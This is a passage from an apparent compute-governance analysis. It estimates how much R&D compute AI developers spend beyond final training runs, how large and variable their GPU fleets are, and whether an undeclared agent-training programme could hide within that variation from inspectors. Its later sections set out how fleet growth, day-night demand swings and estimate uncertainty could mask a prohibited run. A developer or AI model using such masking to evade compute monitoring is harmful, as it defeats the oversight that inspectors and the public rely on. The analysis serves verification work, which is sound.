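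The R&D totals come from the companies, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu converted the FLOP each model used into dollars with the formula given earlier. They did not know the utilisation or the price per GPU-hour, so they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. In each of 50,000 draws, they applied the same price and utilisation to all the models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This makes the spread wider than separate draws for each model would, because an error in the price affects every model in the same direction.

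The largest uncertainty for MiniMax is its video model Hailuo 02. MiniMax disclosed too little to estimate the model's training compute with any precision, so Denain and Wu gave it a 90% range of $5–51 million, with a median of $18 million. The top of that range is more than their estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs together. They consider the median reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, and developers tend to spend more on training products that earn more.

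Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, or about $17 million. Adding back $5 million for Hailuo 02 would raise the share to 16%, and adding back $51 million would raise it to 48%. The multiplier could then be anywhere from about two to about six, so the lower end of the "4 to 10" range is much less certain than the upper end.

The figures for Z.ai have a different weakness. The $216 million consists of fees paid to outside compute providers and leaves out the company's own hardware, so the true share in final runs may be lower than 12.3%. Z.ai's spending also grew very fast. In a separate compilation, Epoch AI puts its R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. If both figures count the same things, only $33 million is left for the half-year before. (They may not quite match. For MiniMax, the compilation gives $142 million for nine months, slightly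 more than Denain and Wu have for twelve.)

Fast growth makes a company look more research-heavy than it is, because much of the spending comes late in the window and some of it probably pays for models released after the window closes. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so all three multipliers may be somewhat too high for a developer with steady spending.

### Where Olmo 3's hours went

None of the three companies has published what its experiments were. The best public account is for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The paper *Olmo 3* puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training and the stages that extend it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

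The nine days included a good deal of repetition. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters) in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. Evaluating the results and choosing a model took another 12 hours. Evaluation takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because they write long answers to every test question. The next stage, preference tuning, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. A full set of trials took only about 18 hours, but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. The reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to similar problems.

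After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. This took about 113,000 more GPU-hours, which the $2.75 million does not include.

The 56 days also leave out the research behind the method, which the team developed on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the whole project's compute at 8.34 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, this is about $17 million, six times the published figure for the 32-billion-parameter model. The final runs for all the models took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and the other 82% went to trials of settings and data, comparisons and failed runs.

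This is the only one of these multipliers that comes from measured GPU-hours. At 5.6, it is near the middle of the three companies' range, which Morrison and colleagues take as corroboration. The agreement is encouraging, but the figures don't cover quite the same things. A company's R&D total includes basic research and models it never releases, while Morrison and colleagues measured one family of models. Their GPU-hour count also leaves out the generation of synthetic training data, which the Olmo team did on a government supercomputer with different chips. With data generation included, final runs used about 16% of the total energy.

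Morrison and colleagues also report how much of each stage was development rather than final runs:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Share that was development | GPU-hours in all per hour of final run |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 97.5% | 40 |
| Preference tuning | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% | 11–14 |
| All stages | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The company-wide multipliers cover every kind of research, from pre-training experiments to video models, so they can't show how much experimentation agent training needs. For Olmo 3, the multiplier for reinforcement learning was two to two and a half times the overall one. The project used about 1.4 million GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, of which only 100,000–130,000 went to the final runs. The rest was used to test rewards, ways of generating rollouts, and other settings.

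The multiplier of 11–14 needs adjustment before it is applied to the largest developers. Morrison and colleagues attribute the low pre-training multiplier to final runs that are large compared with the experiments before them. Olmo 3's final reinforcement-learning runs used only about a tenth as many GPU-hours as its main pre-training run. If a developer's final reinforcement-learning run is as large as its pre-training run, its reinforcement-learning multiplier may be closer to 3. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also involved little of the long tool use that agent training requires, and new kinds of tasks need their own experiments.

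### Dollars, GPU-hours and FLOP

The multipliers would probably be smaller if measured in FLOP rather than spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and chips sit idle between runs. If, for example, OpenAI's final runs in 2024 had 30% utilisation and the rest of its R&D had 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending, and the multiplier would fall from about ten to under six. Lower utilisation in research would make the gap smaller in FLOP, not larger as Morrison and colleagues write, because an inefficient experiment does less arithmetic for the same money.

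The difference may be smaller for reinforcement learning, where even final runs leave chips idle. In Olmo 3's runs, the GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time because generating rollouts took around eight times as long as training on them.

### Whether a follower needs fewer experiments

A company that copies known methods should be able to skip some of this. Denain and Wu point out that a frontier developer has to test many ideas to learn which ones work at scale. A follower can learn from publications and rumours, study how a competitor's model behaves, or train on its output. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower choose where to spend its effort.

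MiniMax's higher share in final runs fits this argument, as does Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is almost the same as Z.ai's, so the support for the argument depends on the uncertain cost of a video model. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is more sceptical, noting that MiniMax and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, but this is not independent evidence because it relies on the same two companies.

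Much smaller projects can use far less research compute relative to their final training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two language models, the larger with 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. The main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. That is about 1.5 total GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of successful training, although the total may leave out smaller trials. DeepSeek's R1 falls in between, at 3.6 total GPU-hours for each GPU-hour of R1's own training, if R1-Zero counts as the experiment that prepared R1. This figure excludes earlier tests on a smaller model.

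These cases suggest that the multiplier depends mostly on how much a developer still has to find out. A team repeating a published method on a familiar kind of task might need less than twice the compute of the final run, while a team working out new rewards and environments for agents could need ten times the compute of its final run or more.

### Compute with no released model

Inspectors can compare a released model with the developer's records. If they know the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, they can estimate how much compute pre-training should have taken and check that against the declared GPU-hours. For DeepSeek-V3, a general formula came within about 10% of the reported figure. Reinforcement learning is harder to check this way, but the finished model at least shows that a run took place and what it achieved.

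Most research compute does not go into the final run of a released model. By Epoch AI's figures, about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to other work. At $2 per GPU-hour, this is 2.25 billion GPU-hours, around 15,000 times what DeepSeek used to get from V3 to R1. Nearly all of it was presumably ordinary research. But the developer's own logs and saved files are the only record of an abandoned experiment or a crashed reinforcement-learning run, so outsiders cannot use a published product to confirm what the chips were doing.

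The sums have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between these uses and serving customers. If its final runs took the same 10–23% as those of the other three companies, about $4.6–5.3 billion in six months went to compute that did not produce a released model.

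Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation among three measurements that the company wants to share with the public. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. With that access, they could compare the research total with the logs of individual experiments, which nobody can do from the published models alone.

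## How large the fleets are and how much their use varies

A developer's spending on compute gives only a rough idea of how many chips it has available at one time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public estimates of that number, for five American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Fleet in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
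| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figures include rented chips and cover chips used for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents using its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of many simulated estimates, and some of the inputs are guesses.

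The five fleets total about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number in operation worldwide at about 16 million, so well over half of the world's AI computing power was outside these fleets.

Epoch AI released the estimates on 3 September 2026, and its changelog listed no revisions a week later. It gives a mid-2026 figure only for SpaceXAI, which had access to around 1.1 million H100e of its parent company's chips.

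### From power and company filings to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She doesn't say which point in each year the figures refer to, but Epoch AI takes them as year-end values.

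Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts a fleet's power into a number of chips by dividing it by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A 1.9 GW fleet would be about 1.3 million H100e if it were all H100s and 2.3 million if it were all GB200s. OpenAI had a mixture, which Epoch AI infers from the chips Nvidia had sold a few months before each expansion.

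Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other building needs, in which case the fleet would be smaller. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which gave 1.64 million H100e. This is a stronger check than Erdil's on his R1 estimate, because it doesn't reuse the first estimate's main input. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, for which the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method.

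For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 GW from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI told investors, in what appears to be the same memo, that "scale is now a real differentiator". But Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests an even smaller fleet, since it was about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while 1.4 GW is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google.

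Data-centre analysis partly supports the estimate of Anthropic's fleet size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. A second site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, probably serves Anthropic too. The two sites would account for roughly half the estimate, and Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips.

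Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, so the main uncertainty is the labs' share. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, that about 69% of this was running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips, with a plausible range of 32–67%. Google has disclosed only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs some of DeepMind's models for business customers. Meta also uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33–80%, and calls this estimate "vibe-sy".

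SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which its parent company SpaceX described in its stock-market filing. Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs (about 276,000 H100e), and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 newer ones (about 278,000 H100e). Epoch AI adds 30,000–120,000 H100e for rented chips. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher total than the table does, 635,000 H100e, and assumes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

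All these figures count the chips available to a developer, including any that were idle. They also depend partly on how "available" is defined. Epoch AI excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably could not move those chips to research anyway.

### How OpenAI divides its fleet

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, of which about $5 billion, or roughly 70%, went to R&D. In 2025 it split its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. Spending on both grew, but spending on serving customers grew much faster, from about $2 billion to about $8 billion.

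If the even split in spending also holds for chips, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, mostly for work that doesn't produce a released model. The split in chips could be somewhat different because a dollar may not buy the same computing power for training as for serving. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper equipment.

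OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the company's court case with Elon Musk that it plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple, because newer chips also do more computation per dollar.

How much the fleet grows with the budget depends on rental prices. Google is due to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are chips of the GB200's generation, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than double the $2 used for most conversions so far. OpenAI probably pays less under its long contracts. But if prices like this became common, much of the extra spending would go toward higher prices, and the fleet would grow less than the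 budget.

### Growth from month to month

The intervals in the first table show how uncertain outsiders are about the size of the fleets, not how much the fleets vary. OpenAI, whose interval is 1.3 to 2.2 million chips, can count the chips it rents. An inspector with a complete inventory wouldn't have this uncertainty either, but would still see the fleet grow and its use change from day to day.

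Growth is the easiest of these changes to measure. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and gives the constant monthly growth rate that would lead from one to the other.

| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | Increase | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 times | 12% |
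| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 times | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 times | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 times | 10% |

These growth rates are rough because the starting and ending fleet sizes are both uncertain, especially for Anthropic, whose two estimates use different methods. Even so, a count of any of these fleets would have been about 10% out of date after a month. If OpenAI's fleet triples in 2026, it will grow by just under 10% a month on average. At that rate, it would have added about 170,000 H100e in January.

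Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power. OpenAI's electricity use rose about 10% a month in 2025 while its computing power rose about 13%, because its new chips did more computation per watt. An observer who tracked only electricity would have underestimated the growth in computing power.

New capacity also tends to arrive in large blocks. The first phase of Colossus 2 roughly doubled the capacity of SpaceX's own sites when it came online, which Epoch AI thinks happened by October 2025. The second phase followed by April 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone, at about 280,000 H100e, equalled nearly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI lost the same chips. Because one contract can change a developer's fleet this much, an average monthly rate is a poor estimate for any particular month.

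Chips also take time to go into service after a developer or cloud company buys them. Epoch AI assumes a lag of six weeks to six months between a sale and a working chip, but notes that detailed evidence is lacking. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported that installation took about three months, and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, many GB200 systems sat unused for months because their racks overheated. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, about 1.5 million H100e of Google's chips were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at the end of 2025. That figure depends on the assumed lag, so it could be well off.

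### Day and night

Customers use AI services more by day than by night. According to the *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek serves customers from all its inference nodes when demand is high and reassigns some of them to research and training at night. Each node is a server with eight H800 chips.

Over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek's service used 278 nodes (2,224 chips) at its peak and 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips) on average, 18% below the peak. The chips the service did not need outside its peak could supply about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. In about 15 days, that would match the 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1.

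These figures cover one day at one company, a month after the release of R1 brought it a rush of new users. A service with customers worldwide should see flatter demand because their busy hours fall at different times. If OpenAI reserved half its fleet for peak demand and had the same 18% difference, about 9% of the fleet, or 160,000 H100e, would be free on average. OpenAI has not published the true figure, which could be much smaller.

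DeepSeek did not leave all the freed chips idle, so its total chip use would vary less than customer demand. An inspector who expected a fixed number of chips to serve customers would see some of them switch to training every night, even though nothing improper was happening.

Research use of GPUs is harder to predict. The Information calls training "bursty" because GPU use jumps when researchers start a set of runs and drops while they study the results and decide what to try next, and it considers serving customers more consistent. No developer has published measurements showing how large these bursts are across a whole fleet. Contracts also make utilization vary over longer periods. Friar writes that OpenAI commits to capacity years in advance, and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

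### Interruptions in long runs

Large training runs stop often, because thousands of chips work in step and a fault in one can halt them all. The standard account is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of pre-training on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta could restart the run quickly and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so these frequent interruptions wasted relatively little compute.

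Reinforcement learning may lose more time, because it also depends on environments, graders and inference software. The Olmo 3 team lost at least one of about five days of reinforcement learning in 2025, mostly to an unstable cluster. Llama 3's training lost less than a tenth of its time, but the Olmo team had a much smaller cluster and presumably fewer engineers to maintain it. Xiaomi did not publish how much time it lost to the restarts of its MiMo-V2.6 run in 2026.

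Deliberate stops can last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It could have left the chips idle or given them to other research or to customers, and it has not disclosed which it did. Records of the fleet would show either idle chips or a sudden increase in some other kind of work.

### The reports of low utilisation at xAI

In spring 2026 many outlets reported that xAI used only 11% of its chips. The story began with an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had just taken over as xAI's president. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, published in April, quotes him as calling the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low", but gives no percentage. He planned to improve that performance significantly within two months.

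The 11% figure, from The Information's later report, is a share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. A researcher at a rival company called it appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting above 40%.

Every chip could have been busy while doing a ninth of its peak arithmetic, so the memo's 11% figure doesn't imply that any were idle. Later retellings changed that meaning. Wccftech's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, suggests that about 60,000 chips were working and the rest were idle. Nicolls was also writing about training, so the 11% may not apply to the chips that served Grok's users.

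Wccftech contrasts xAI with Meta and Google, which it says reach up to 43% and 46% utilisation across their fleets. These figures match the published utilisation of two individual pre-training runs, Meta's Llama 3 in 2024 and Google's PaLM in 2022. If the figures come from those runs, Wccftech is comparing xAI's recent average with other companies' best runs, which doesn't show how efficiently Meta or Google used their chips in 2026.

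Separately, xAI reportedly had trouble filling its data centres. The New York Times report mentioned earlier, that Colossus used less than half its capacity in 2025, seems to be about this. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had problems with delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other sites. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* adds that the site may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Idle chips are available for other work, unlike chips running a badly optimised training job.

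A developer that raised utilisation from 11% to 40% would get about 3.6 times as much arithmetic from the same chips in the same number of GPU-hours. Epoch AI does not model utilisation, so its fleet estimates would not change. If Nicolls's plan succeeded, xAI may have greatly increased the computation it does for training in two months without adding any chips.

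## The size of an undeclared agent training programme

Any estimate of the size of an undeclared programme has to start from the training runs that developers have disclosed. The largest of these used about a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. Over three months, repeating the largest would occupy about 3% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and repeating the run behind Xiaomi's coding agent would occupy about 0.03%.

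### The disclosed runs side by side

The GPU-hour figures in the table vary in reliability. DeepSeek counted its own GPU-hours, the figure for MiMo-V2.6-Pro is based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the figure for Grok 4 is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the model's entire training.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | RL GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
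| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | GPU-hours | 147,000 | 5.3% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | A ratio | About 123 million | About 100%, unit not stated | xAI |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | GPU-hours | 100,000–130,000 | About 10% of GPU-hours | Morrison and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | A share of pre-training cost | Over 266,000, if the base is V3 | Over 10% | DeepSeek |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | A ratio | Unknown | Over 100% for all post-training, unit not stated | Cursor |
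| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | A share of total compute | 15–100 million, with continued pre-training | At most 5.7 times | Cursor |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) | Dollars | About 1.3 million | 9–21% of cost | Calculated from Xiaomi's figures |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Number of chips for the whole run | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody |

Most of these figures leave out experiments before the final run, though the figure for R1 includes R1-Zero. The estimates below exclude pre-training because an undeclared programme could start from an existing base model.

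The ratios are a poor guide to size because the base models differ so much. They are also easy to overgeneralise. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, cites Composer 1.5, R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models as signs that post-training now takes more compute than pre-training at frontier labs, but R1's share was about 5% and OpenAI has published no ratio.

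The runs have not grown steadily either. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out fourteen months after xAI's Grok 4 but used about a hundredth as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning.

The training runs for R1, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Grok 4 are convenient reference points because they differ so much in size. However, only Xiaomi's run, for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is known to have consisted mostly of agent tasks.

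### Three sizes of run on OpenAI's fleet

Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1,743,000 H100e. If the fleet stayed at that size for a year, it could supply 1,743,000 × 8,760, or about 15.3 billion H100e-hours. The number of chips a run occupies also depends on how long it lasts:

chips occupied = GPU-hours ÷ (days × 24)

The table uses 90 days for all three runs and counts each GPU-hour as one H100e-hour. That conversion is correct for R1's H800s, which have the same peak rate as the H100, but it is an assumption for Xiaomi, which has not named its chips.

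| Run | H100e-hours | Share of the fleet's year | Chips occupied for 90 days | Share of the fleet's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.147 million | 0.001% | 70 | 0.004% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.3 million | 0.009% | 600 | 0.03% |
| Half of Grok 4 | 123 million | 0.8% | 57,000 | 3.3% |

Composer 2.5 falls between the last two. Cursor's own training, including continued pre-training, would occupy 7,000–46,000 chips for 90 days.

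DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's runs were much shorter than 90 days, and Grok 4's may have been too. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi's run used "thousands of GPUs", which fits the estimate of about 10,000 chips. Doing the same training in less time takes more chips at once, so the run stands out more while it lasts, but it uses the same share of the year's compute. For example, if Grok 4's reinforcement learning filled all 200,000 chips of Colossus, the same number of chips would be more than 11% of OpenAI's fleet.

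The share also rises if the run can use only the chips assigned to R&D. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, so the 57,000 chips would be 6.5% of the R&D half.

SpaceXAI had a much smaller fleet of 615,000 H100e, which could supply 5.4 billion H100e-hours a year. Half of Grok 4's training would take 2.3% of that annual supply, or 9.3% of the chips for 90 days. By mid-2026 the company had about 1.1 million H100e available, and the same 90-day run would have taken about 5% of them.

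### Adding the experiments

A final run is only part of a programme. At the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, spending on R&D compute was roughly 4 to 10 times the spending on final runs. The table applies these multipliers to the Grok 4 case and spreads the total over a year.

| Size of the programme | H100e-hours | Share of OpenAI's year | Share of SpaceXAI's year |
|---|---|---|---|
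| Final run only | 123 million | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 4 times the final run | 492 million | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 10 times the final run | 1.23 billion | 8.1% | 23% |

The larger programme would occupy 140,000 chips in OpenAI's fleet all year. A programme built around a run like Xiaomi's would use less than 0.1% of the fleet, even with the multiplier of 10.

The true multiplier could well be lower, because the company-wide figures include research that an agent programme doesn't need. A developer that already trains reasoning models also has most of the training software and a good idea of which settings work. With a multiplier of about 3, which may be more accurate for a run as large as pre-training, the programme would take 2.4% of OpenAI's compute for the year.

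Experiments on small models can also use little compute in absolute terms. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours for an entire study, plus 3,500 for generating environments and tasks. That is less than half of what DeepSeek used to get from V3 to R1. The main set of experiments had 324 runs, averaging about 100 GPU-hours each. It is unclear how much such results help with a model seventy times larger. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model accounted for most of a further 5,000 GPU-hours.

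The multiplier could also be higher. At 14, the top of the range for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the Grok 4 case would take 11% of OpenAI's compute for the year. Long agent tasks may need more experiments than Olmo 3's did, and some finished runs fail, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. Using other models to supervise training also takes compute, and according to Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model for which they played a significant role.

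The multiplier leaves out mid-training, which probably contributed more to MiMo-V2.6-Pro's coding score than reinforcement learning did. If a rule against training agents also covered pre-training or mid-training on agent transcripts, the prohibited programme would be larger than any figure in the table. Xiaomi hasn't disclosed enough to calculate how much larger.

### How this compares with the uncertainty and the ordinary changes

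An outsider could not find even the largest of these programmes by estimating the size of OpenAI's fleet. The 90% interval for the fleet runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, a range 16 times as large as the 57,000 chips in the Grok 4 case. Those chips would be between 2.6% and 4.6% of the fleet.

Smaller details of the estimate also matter at this scale. Epoch AI's estimates from electrical power and from cloud spending differ by about 100,000 chips. OpenAI rounds its published power capacity to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower, which is about 46,000 H100e of OpenAI's chips. The chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could add another 436,000 if counted.

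SpaceXAI's interval is narrower, at 551,000–700,000 H100e. The 57,000 chips equal more than a third of its width, and the 10-fold programme's 140,000 chips equal almost all of it.

Even with a complete inventory, inspectors would see legitimate changes larger than the Grok 4 case:

- If OpenAI's fleet grew by just under 10% in January 2026, it added as many chips as the Grok 4 case needs about every ten days.
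- If OpenAI's customer demand varied through the day as DeepSeek's did, about 160,000 H100e would be free on average, nearly three times as many as that run would occupy.
- Anthropic reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes. At $2.00–4.50 per H100e-hour, the extra $3 billion would buy 5–12 times the hours of Grok 4's reinforcement learning.

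These comparisons cover only size. Growth that shows up in an inventory does not hide anything by itself. Whether inspectors could distinguish a programme from the rest of the fleet's work depends on how accurately they can account for that work.

### The argument that a competitive agent would show

Some people expect that a developer would need a conspicuous amount of compute to train an agent that could compete with the best ones. The leading developers seem to find large runs necessary. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that major gains in capability were coming from more reinforcement-learning compute and that the labs were "laser focused" on scaling it. When OpenAI paused training in August, it singled out one of its planned runs for its size.

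If the returns to reinforcement learning are as poor as Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a developer that wanted to overtake its rivals by reinforcement learning alone would need many times their compute, and a small programme would fall well short.

Frontier runs also tend to grow along with the fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It also notes that the total compute of frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If reinforcement-learning runs also grew fourfold in the year after Grok 4, a comparable run in mid-2026 would take about 490 million H100e-hours, or 228,000 chips for 90 days. That run would use 6.5% of OpenAI's chips if its fleet doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 3.5 million H100e. It would use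 21% of SpaceXAI's 1.1 million.

Experiments would increase the programme's compute use. With multipliers of 4 to 10, it would take 6–16% of OpenAI's capacity over a year and between a fifth and a half of SpaceXAI's. A developer would have trouble disguising what half its chips were doing, and it would also have to give up the research or customers those chips could have served.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at about this scale. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that they were Grace Blackwell chips. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them amount to about 253,000 H100e, though that figure covers the whole run, including pre-training. The article calls them server racks, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of GPUs, and 100,000 racks with 72 GPUs each would hold more than 7 million GPUs.

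The argument depends most on two assumptions. One is that xAI's ratio is roughly right and typical of the leading developers, although the better-documented ratios are between 5% and 21%. The other is that competing with the frontier takes frontier-scale reinforcement learning, rather than just a good base model, mid-training on agent transcripts and a modest run at the end. Ord's estimate doesn't settle this. He thinks further large increases in reinforcement-learning compute will soon be impractical, because the earlier ones started from a very low base, and that most future gains from this approach will come from letting models reason for longer. In that case the leaders' runs would stop growing, and a follower would have a fixed amount of compute to match.

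### The argument that it would disappear into the fleet

The opposing argument is that fleets have grown, so a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of them. A run that needed 57,000 chips for 90 days would have used 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 and 3.3% a year later. At the end of 2026 it would use about 1%, if the fleet triples or quadruples during the year. No developer has disclosed a larger reinforcement-learning run since Grok 4.

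PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 more GPUs online for Astra's successor. If these are also GB200s, they would equal about a million H100e, and Epoch AI calculates that a developer with that much compute could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time.

An agent also does not have to lead the field to be useful. The best evidence for this is MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose reinforcement learning would occupy 600 chips for 90 days. Xiaomi compared the finished model with Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI:

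| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software-engineering tasks) | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (work across business applications) | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 31.6 | 31.6 | 30.8 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled version) | 26.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (complex command-line tasks) | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
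| ExploitBench (developing software exploits) | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

On the first three tests, Xiaomi's model is level with the other two models or ahead of them. It is clearly behind both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ExploitBench. Xiaomi ran the comparison itself, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. The scores also reflect mid-training and distillation, which used an unknown amount of compute. Still, an agent that matches Opus 5 on some kinds of long professional work is more than useful, and its reinforcement learning took about a hundredth of the GPU-hours in the Grok 4 case.

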